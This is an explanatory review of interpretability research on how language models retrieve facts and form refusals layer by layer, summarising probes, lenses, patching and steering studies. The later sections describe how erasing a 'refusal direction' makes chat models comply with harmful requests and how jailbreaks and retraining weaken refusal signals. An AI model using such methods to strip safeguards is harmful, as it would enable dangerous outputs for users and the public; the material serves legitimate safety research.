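# How factual recall and refusal interact inside a language model, layer by layer

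## How to read a language model layer by layer

Chat models are the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In factual recall, the model outputs a fact it learned during training, such as someone's birth year. In refusal, it declines to answer because it lacks the fact or because the answer could do harm. One question can trigger both behaviours, and the same stack of computations produces them. The model runs this stack from bottom to top for every word or part of a word it writes.

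Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. They first studied recall and refusal separately, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026 they measure both on the same questions to find out which the model computes first and whether either depends on the other or blocks it. The model might also settle on an answer so early that refusal forms too late to stop it. When a model declines to state a fact, it may have already retrieved that fact if recall comes first, but may never retrieve it if refusal comes first.

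### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Because models differ in their number of layers, researchers often compare them by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.5.

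Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, a position being a token's place in the text. It gives every position a weighted mixture of what that position and the ones before it hold. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, MLPs often do the work of retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites what it finds; each adds its output to it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, one per position, then (leaving out a rescaling step)

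$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

and, written out from the bottom of the stack,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ holds the vectors of the bare tokens. The running total at a position is its residual stream. Since it is a sum, a researcher can single out what one component contributed, or take that contribution away and let the rest of the computation continue.

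After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The reply starts from the scores at the final prompt position, which holds the last token before the model begins to write. Only this position has access to the whole prompt, so any decision that depends on the whole request has to be made there.

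### Two meanings of "earlier"

One event inside a model can come before another in two separate senses, by happening at a lower layer or at an earlier token. A claim that the model "first" retrieves a fact and "then" refuses is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which sense is meant.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) formally states that the vector at a given layer and position depends only on vectors from the layer below, at the same position or to its left. Information therefore moves only to higher layers, at the same or later positions. Suppose a fact about a person first appears at layer 15, at the last token of the person's name. The final position can pick it up at layer 16 at the earliest, so a refusal signal already complete there by layer 12 cannot have drawn on that fact, even though the name comes earlier in the sentence. A refusal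 signal at the final position can interfere with bringing the fact over from the name, but it cannot stop the model from loading facts at the name, because information doesn't move to earlier positions. Only the name itself or the words before it could do that.

A single run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. To write the next, the model appends that token to the text and runs again. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the bottleneck that results. Attention lets each layer read earlier positions, but only from the layer below, so layers 1 to 28 of the next pass cannot read a result that emerged at layer 28 and must compute it again or work without it. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 it carries at most about 17 bits.

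This bottleneck can cause many failures. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment on two-step questions in which the model worked out the first step in too late a layer to finish the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer fixed up to 66% of the failures. The bottleneck also makes the first token of a reply unusually important, because once the model has written "I" or "Sorry", every layer can use that token in the next pass.

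### One question, position by position

A user might ask a model, "In what year was [name] born?", where [name] is a well-known person. The chat software adds markers that end the user's turn and start the model's, and the last marker is at the final prompt position.

At the lowest layers, each vector encodes little beyond its own token. A person's name usually spans several tokens, so the vector at the last one has to gather information from the others through attention before the model can identify the person. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) traced this process in *Patchscopes* using the name "Alexander the Great". They took the vector at the last token from successive layers and inserted each one into a second prompt that made the model describe it. The model described Great Britain first, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

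Once the model has identified the person, it loads facts about them into the residual stream at the name's last token, a stage called subject enrichment. The vectors at the name can reflect that the question is about a year, but they cannot depend on the word "born", which comes after the name. The same opening could lead to "elected" or "married", so the model can select the birth year only at a later token.

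Attribute extraction selects the requested fact and brings it to the final prompt position. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that attributes of the subject arrive there at specific layers, and calls this a handoff. The remaining layers turn the fact into the first output token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that when an answer runs over several tokens, the first tends to appear at a much later layer than the second and third.

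If the name had not referred to anyone in the training data, the model would have had to begin "I don't know" at the same position instead. The vector at that position therefore has to support both recall and refusal.

### Reading the residual stream

The simplest way to inspect that vector partway up is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix after layer $\ell$ as though the remaining layers did not exist:

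$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,h_\ell$$

The output is a ranking of tokens for each layer. The method assumes that middle layers arrange information the way the last layer does, and often they don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two model families the top-ranked token was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

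$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Researchers fit a tuned lens's correction so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This removes most of the distortion but makes it harder to tell at which layer something happens. If a tuned lens shows the right birth year at layer 14, that output became predictable there, but the model may not have finished computing it. Barez and colleagues note that the correction can hide intermediate steps in this way.

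Neither lens is very reliable at early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, and that later layers changed about 80% of those guesses. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, ranks tokens by a vector's average effect on what the model writes now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that this lens's readings are also largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

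A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the vectors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained one on middle-layer vectors at the first output token to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and reached about 75% accuracy across six models. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, the probe scored 76%, while always making the same prediction would have scored 70%. For a smaller Qwen model, the scores were 75% and 57%.

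Difference of means needs no training. Average the vectors over one group of prompts, average them over another, and subtract:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{group A}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{group B}]$$

When group A is refused requests and group B is answered ones, $v$ is the refusal direction. A new vector's component along $v$ measures how strong the refusal signal is.

Both methods require the researcher to choose the property beforehand. Sparse dictionary methods produce candidates automatically by breaking vectors down into a small number of active features, which are directions that correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features and traced how some of them activate others. They got satisfying insight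 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat the resulting diagrams as hypotheses to test on the real model.

### Changing it

Such experiments alter a vector in mid-run and record what happens to the output. Steering adds a direction with some strength $\alpha$, and ablation takes out whatever the vector has along it:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

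Lindsey and colleagues used steering of this kind on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, and the model wrote "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model takes two reasoning steps in one forward pass, first identifying the state and then its capital.

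Activation patching copies a vector from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to change the answer.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of copying matters. Copying a component's activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose refusal requires two signals, one for a dangerous subject and one for a request for instructions. Restoring either signal alone produces no refusal, but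 removing either one prevents it. If there are instead two routes to refusal and each is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing, which could be misread as showing that it played no part. Real models have such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of a component that researchers had removed. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that two processes are independent.

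*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching along a direction can change the output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Steering and patching therefore establish that a change at a given place can alter the behaviour, but further tests are needed to determine whether the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way.

### Why a readable signal need not be a used one

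A lens or a probe can find the birth year in a vector that has no effect on the reply. For example, the vector at the name may still contain the year after the last layer, but because influence moves only upward and rightward, no layer remains to carry the year to the final position.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a truth probe can decode and what affects the model's output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then broke the probe down into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out data, the difference between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5%,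 so the ranking is better supported than the size of the difference.

A probe can also find the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, as a final-layer probe did in 74% of such trials in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer vectors that influenced the count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. So if a probe fails to find a fact, the model may still have retrieved it.

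### How recall and refusal could be related

Four relations are possible, and each leaves a different trace.

| Relation | Trace in the layer readings | Trace under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before retrieval | The refusal signal is strong at a depth where the fact is still absent | If refusal also blocks retrieval, removing its signal makes the fact appear |
| Retrieval before refusal | The fact is readable below the layers where refusal forms | Removing the refusal signal leaves those lower readings as they were |
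| Refusal depends on retrieval | Something retrieved, if only recognition of the name, precedes refusal | Removing what the model retrieved weakens or abolishes the refusal |
| Parallel processes that compete | Both signals grow, in no fixed order | Weakening either leaves the other intact, and the stronger one decides the output |

The second and third relations are easy to confuse because retrieval comes first in both and layer readings alone cannot distinguish them. The fourth has a precedent outside refusal research. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traced two processes through the residual stream, one promoting a fact from training and the other a counterfactual, and treated the output as the result of competition between them. A model could also follow different relations in different cases, such as one for checking an unfamiliar name and another for checking a dangerous request.

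An early answer preempts a refusal if it stops one that would otherwise have formed. To show this, an experimenter has to remove or delay the answer and see a refusal appear that was absent before. Finding the answer at a lower layer than the usual refusal signal supports only the weaker claim that retrieval comes before refusal.

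## How a model retrieves a fact

Most experiments on factual recall use prompts that name a subject and a relation but leave out the answer, which researchers call the attribute. For example, a model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, each complete about 1,200 such prompts. It describes three steps, which later work mostly refines. First, MLPs in the lower layers add information about the subject, a step called subject enrichment. Information about the relation then moves to the final prompt position. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute.

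### The evidence for three steps

Attention in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Together they add the following at position $t$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})_t = \sum_{j}\sum_{s\le t} A^{j}_{ts}\,W^{j}\,h_{\ell-1,s}$$

Here $A^{j}_{ts}$ is the share of head $j$'s attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$, and $W^{j}$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. Geva and colleagues set $A$ to zero between the final position and the subject, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop at lower layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation before the subject, whichever of the two comes first in the prompt.

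One measure of what the subject's vector contains by then is the share of the logit lens's top 50 tokens, at the subject's last token, that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's bare token vectors. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 lowered the share by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so part of the rise could be an artefact. It probably isn't all artefact, because the share keeps climbing in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

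Attention then usually adds the attribute itself at the final position. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The same token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention selects it from among many others.

Attribute extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the higher attention layers an early-layer copy of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Early-layer copies of the vectors at other positions reduced the rate less, which suggests that those vectors need little processing before the final position can use them.

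The model has to load facts this broadly because a token can't attend to the words after it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens and can attend to words on both sides. In that model, the first layer merges the wording of the relation into the subject's vectors, and letting the subject attend to those words alone recovered 84% of the measured effect.

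Newer models show enrichment too, though MLPs may not always contribute the most to it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear readout at the subject's tokens recovers the answer less well at the bottom layer than at the best higher layer. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues scrambled the subject with noise in 17 models and restored one component at a time. The early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, as before, but the earliest attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence for Qwen is somewhat inconsistent. In a second test, putting the scrambled signal back into those attention layers barely changed the result, and the difference reappeared only when the team zeroed five layers at once.

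### Several weak contributions to one answer

The third step sounds like a lookup that returns one fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something looser in Pythia-2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts on ten relations. One was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the residual stream is a sum, so is the score of any token $a$, apart from a rescaling step:

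$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = \sum_{c} w_a^\top c$$

where $c$ runs over everything that has gone into the final position's vector and $w_a$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $a$. Each head's term can be split further according to the position it read from.

Four kinds of component raise the score of "Italy". Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads read from "country of" and promote countries in general, without favoring the correct one. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final position also promote countries in general. Italy scores highest because it is the token that all four promote. Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the final score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding a few components that lowered it. All four are needed; on the country prompts, for example, cutting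 the MLPs off from the output tripled the model's prediction error, and cutting off the relation heads raised it about eightfold.

Subject heads also promote facts that the prompt doesn't ask for. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. On the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" ranked third, behind "Italy" and "Albania". A fact that a lens detects at the final position may therefore be a by-product of the subject's name rather than an answer the model was about to give.

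This changes the third step somewhat. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all for country attributes, whereas Geva and colleagues describe the final position as using the relation to query the subject. The route may also differ with model size. In Pythia-6.9B, a head that attended only to the relation's words still favoured the right sport for each athlete. This preference vanished when Chughtai and colleagues blocked those words from attending to the athlete's name, so some information about the athlete had reached the final position through the relation's words. The dataset is small and consists largely of sports and places, and the percentages come from one model.

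### The relation takes effect before the answer

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used activation patching to measure how far apart the relation and the subject arrive in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from eight families, including capitals, official languages, plurals and chemical symbols. Each test copied the vector at the final position from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt, at every second layer.

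The relation test uses a receiver prompt about the capital of France and a donor prompt about the language of France. If the output changes from "Paris" to "French", the copied vector controls which relation the model applies. The test for the entity (Agarwal's word for the subject) uses a donor prompt about the capital of Japan and succeeds if the output becomes "Tokyo". Onset is the first layer at which more than 40% of transfers succeed, provided the next tested layer also exceeds 40%.

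| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 31% |

At a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order stays the same in all four models at every threshold Agarwal tried.

In a harder test, the receiver and donor prompts differ in both country and relation. The receiver prompt is about the capital of France, and the donor prompt is about the language of Japan. Middle-layer patches mostly produce "French", the donor's relation applied to the receiver's country, while late patches mostly produce "Japanese", the donor's own answer. The switch happens within two tested layers of the entity onset in every model.

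Agarwal then patched the entity's own token instead of the final position. In early and middle layers, this switched the answer 90 to 100% of the time, compared with about 2.4% for patches at the final position. In late layers the pattern reversed, with patches switching the answer 2 to 4% of the time at the entity and 88 to 97% at the final position. He interprets the late onset as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge".

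The first half of that claim is well supported, but the experiment doesn't establish the second. Replacing the vector at "France" in a very early layer is hardly different from typing "Japan", so success there shows only that the model can still work out "Tokyo" from what it receives. It may not have retrieved anything yet. The entity onset marks the depth at which the final position holds a specific answer, because the test looks for "Tokyo", the donor's finished answer, regardless of what form the information about Japan took earlier. Every template also puts the relation before the entity ("The capital of France is"), so the model can start selecting the relevant fact at the entity itself. It can't do this when the relation comes after the entity, as in a question that ends in "born".

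Probes can also identify the relation at the point of recall. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes on what individual attention heads add just before the answer. The probes distinguished five relations with about 90% accuracy in four chat models, but accuracy was only about 65% with just the part that the heads had read from the subject's last token. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the prompt, although this is only probe evidence.

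### How much processing the name needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, come closer to finding the layer at which enrichment itself happens. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. On a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors at the name by copying them from one layer into every higher layer. They then found the lowest layer they could copy from with the model still writing "German". On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, or 14% and 22% of the depth, though for some facts it was layer 15 or even 20.

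Only some of the layers below that point are necessary. To find them, Hochman and colleagues searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that suffices only if none is removed. They gave all other layers vectors from a run with a different name, such as Bill Gates. The paths had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the bare token vectors as a step. In 33.1% of the Llama cases and 78.6% of the Qwen cases, the path skipped at least one layer. So no single layer holds a given fact, and often no unbroken block of layers does either.

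When Hochman and colleagues let the search run past its usual stopping point, it found a second path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much higher, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and layer 18.1 in Qwen. If an experimenter removes a fact where the model normally loads it, higher layers may still supply it. The researchers don't know whether models use the second paths in ordinary runs. The paths might be leftovers from training that only become active when someone intervenes on the model.

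Two further results complicate the idea that the vector at a name first accumulates facts and later positions then read them. The first test supplied the finished vector to the higher layers but gave the lower layers the wrong name. If only the finished vector mattered, the model should still have answered correctly. It failed in 44.5% of the Llama cases and 56% of the Qwen cases, so later positions often pick up something from the name before its vector is complete. The second test used Patchscopes, the method that had decoded "Alexander the Great" step by step, to look for the person's identity along the path. It recovered the full name in only 12.9% of the Llama paths and 9.1% of the Qwen paths, so a model can apparently recall a fact about someone without passing through a state that this method decodes as that person.

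The freezing test finds the depth after which no further processing of the name is needed, but the fact may not be complete at that depth, since heads and MLPs at later positions can still do part of the lookup.

### Single neurons for single names

The opposite possibility is that a name has one narrow point of access. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for it among the neurons of the MLPs. A neuron here is a unit that responds to one pattern in the residual stream and adds one fixed vector to it. For 200 well-known entities they ran varied prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and scored every neuron at the end of the name by

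$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation of activation}}$$

with activations measured relative to the neuron's behaviour on unrelated prompts. The neuron with the highest score, strong and steady whatever the prompt asks, is the candidate "entity cell".

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these cells lay in layers 0 to 5 of 28. Barack Obama's is in layer 2. Reversing its activation and tripling its strength cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of normal and left recall of facts about Trump at 99.6%. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X", replaced the vector there with an average entity vector, and switched on only the original entity's cell. A correct answer appeared among the top five tokens for 63.3% of the questions, against 1.8% when they switched on some other entity's cell. The 63.3%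 figure is generous because it covers only cells that had passed the first test and questions the model could already answer, with the strength tuned separately for each entity.

The same cell usually responds to misspellings of a name, and to "Paris" in several scripts, so it is not tied to one string of letters. Some entities in the published list also share a cell, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy.

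The evidence is weaker in other models. Qwen3-8B also has early cells, but their effects are less clean. In OLMo-7B, 37 cells passed the suppression test, and 23 of those passed the switching-on test. For OpenLLaMA-7B the numbers were 33 and 12, and for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B they were 40 and 5. Entity cells are therefore a finding about Qwen2.5-7B that may not extend to other models. Where they exist, they are compatible with distributed retrieval, since a neuron in layer 2 could identify Obama and several later layers could then load the facts.

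The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B has the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells pass the suppression test. In this model, at least, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant barely changed the entry point to recall.

### When the answer reaches the final position

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured at which layer the answer becomes readable at the final position, where the reply begins. He asked four chat models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers (countries, cities, languages and sports), so that many questions shared each answer. For each answer and layer, he averaged the final-position vectors of all questions to which the model gave that answer. He then checked how often a new question's vector was closest to the average for its own answer.

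In Llama-3.1-8B this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other three models had a similar jump, at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 26 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. The answer onset depth is therefore between 47% and 71% of the way up the model. The jump was much smaller for sports. In all models the vectors kept getting closer together for about ten layers after the jump, so the answer doesn't settle at a single layer.

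Rana also tested whether the model uses the information he could read from the vector. For questions the model had answered wrongly, he moved the vector by the difference between the right answer's average and the given answer's average. This corrected 0 to 1% of the errors before the onset and 83 to 97% at 90% of the depth, where random moves of the same length corrected 2 to 4%. Late moves are large and close to the output, so their success is less surprising. But size alone doesn't explain the early failures, because in Llama-3.2-1B, early moves much larger than ones that worked at the onset still corrected at most 4%.

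The averages track the answer the model gives, whether or not it is correct. For some wrong answers, the correct answer was a close second at the onset, mostly on questions that the model got right when given four options to choose from. The final position can therefore hold a fact that doesn't appear in the reply. Rana excluded replies that hedged or refused, so the onset depths describe only questions that the model answered.

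The measurements on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which all have 32 layers, can be put side by side.

| Event | Position | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name needs no further processing | Name | 4.6 on average | 0.14 | Hochman and colleagues |
| The relation controls the output | Final | 10 | 0.31 | Agarwal |
| The answer becomes readable | Final | 15 | 0.47 | Rana |
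| The specific answer controls the output | Final | 20 | 0.63 | Agarwal |

The model versions, prompts and criteria differ, so the exact distances between rows mean little. But "the layer where the fact is retrieved" could refer to the first row or to either of the last two. These are at different positions and up to half the network apart. If a refusal signal formed at the final position around layer 12, one researcher could correctly report that the model retrieved the fact before refusing, and another could correctly report the reverse.

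## Where a refusal is written

"The layer where the model refuses" could refer to any of several steps, as could "the layer where it retrieves the fact". To decline a harmful request, a chat model has to represent it differently from harmless ones in its residual stream, then shift its output towards declining, and finally produce particular words, such as "I'm sorry", in its top layers. These steps can happen at different depths and at different tokens, and researchers can easily measure one and report it as another.

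### A direction that controls refusal

Most of this research builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, the chat markers that follow the user's text. For every layer and template position, they took the difference of means, subtracting the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones.

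Arditi and colleagues picked one of these differences per model as the refusal direction and tested its causal role in two ways. To test whether refusal needs the direction, they erased it during the forward pass. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then refused far less often. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

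The researchers chose the candidate direction whose removal most reduced refusals of held-out harmful requests. A candidate qualified only if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed the model's output on them. They also excluded the top fifth of the layers, because a direction from there might just represent the word "I", which begins many refusals. Suppressing that word would reveal little about why the model was about to produce it.

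The selected layers range in depth from 26% (layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B) to 78% (layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B), with a median of 56%. The selected position is the final one in nine of the 13 models. In both Llama 3 models it is four tokens earlier, at the marker that closes the user's turn.

Interventions work best at these layers, but refusal may be determined elsewhere. The selection method favours a layer where the two averages separate cleanly and enough later layers remain to act on an added vector. Refusal could be determined in earlier layers, in a form that a difference of averages captures badly, or in later layers that combine the direction with other information. The removal test doesn't settle this, because Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer, whichever layer it came from.

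### Removing it one layer at a time

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, came closer to locating the dependence by intervening at a single layer per run. They studied models that accept speech and pass it to an ordinary language model. A synthetic voice read out harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. To measure how strongly the model leaned towards refusal, they compared the scores $z_t$ of possible first tokens:

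$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}$$

$R$ contains tokens that open refusals, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains tokens that open compliant answers, such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, $G$ averaged 6.85 on harmful requests. Each row of the table gives the change when Foo and Lee removed the direction only at that layer.

| Layer | Relative depth | Change in $G$ |
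|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| 14 | 0.50 | −2.51 |
| 16 | 0.57 | −7.10 |
| 17 | 0.61 | −9.19 |
| 20 | 0.71 | −5.43 |

At layer 26 the effect was still about half its maximum. Removing random directions changed $G$ by 0.02 at most.

At layer 8, a probe could already separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction barely affected the output. A probe can therefore detect a distinction that the output barely depends on. The separation is partly an artefact, because the harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. This was still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8, so the difference between the two layers is better supported than the size of the effect.

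Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered $G$ by 6.01. Perhaps the higher layers normally compensate when a direction is removed at only one layer, so single removals understate what the lower layers contribute. The joint result doesn't prove this, because removing the direction at layer 15 alone has a large effect. Foo and Lee therefore say that they have located what the refusal score depends on, "not where refusal is computed".

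A change in the score also doesn't guarantee a change in the reply. In four models, removing the direction at one layer within the sensitive range (layer 16 in Qwen2.5-Omni) lowered $G$ by similar amounts, between 5.6 and 7.7. But this turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. The models that changed least leaned more strongly towards refusal to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

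### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and they acknowledge that it might equally represent harm or danger. They can't separate these possibilities with their data, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. In the yoga example, Gemma's objection about strained bodies would make sense if the added vector had made the model represent yoga as dangerous.

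To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They then examined the last token of the user's instruction and the final prompt position, where the template ends. The whole instruction is available at both positions. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that part of the refusal forms on those tokens.

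At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed one cluster from refused harmful instructions and another from accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster was nearer to the harmful instructions the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. At the last instruction token, these cases grouped by harmfulness. At the final position they grouped by the model's behaviour, so accepted harmful instructions lay closer to the accepted harmless ones.

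The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the last instruction token, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless instructions, so the refusal rate alone cannot show that the directions do different things.

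Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal with a reply-inversion task. They stated what a user wanted to do, asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because a harmful request now calls for an affirmative word.

| The user wants to make | No steering | Steering by harmfulness | Steering towards refusal |
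|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | "No" | towards harmful: "Certainly" | "No" |
| a bomb | "Certainly" | towards harmless: "No" | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict both ways. The "No" for the cake after refusal steering is weak evidence, since the model would have answered "No" anyway. The bomb result is more informative, because if the refusal direction represented harm, adding more of it should have reinforced "Certainly". Instead the model answered that making a bomb could not cause harm, which suggests that the steering pushed it towards negative words rather than changing its judgement.

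This also limits what we can claim the refusal direction represents. In an online discussion, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting words that convey refusal and fit the context. They left open whether models represent declining as a concept at all.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the reply-inversion test on newer models. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. These flips support a causal role for the direction, although most replies did not change.

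Other evidence also suggests that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high under some jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harmfulness signal largely intact.

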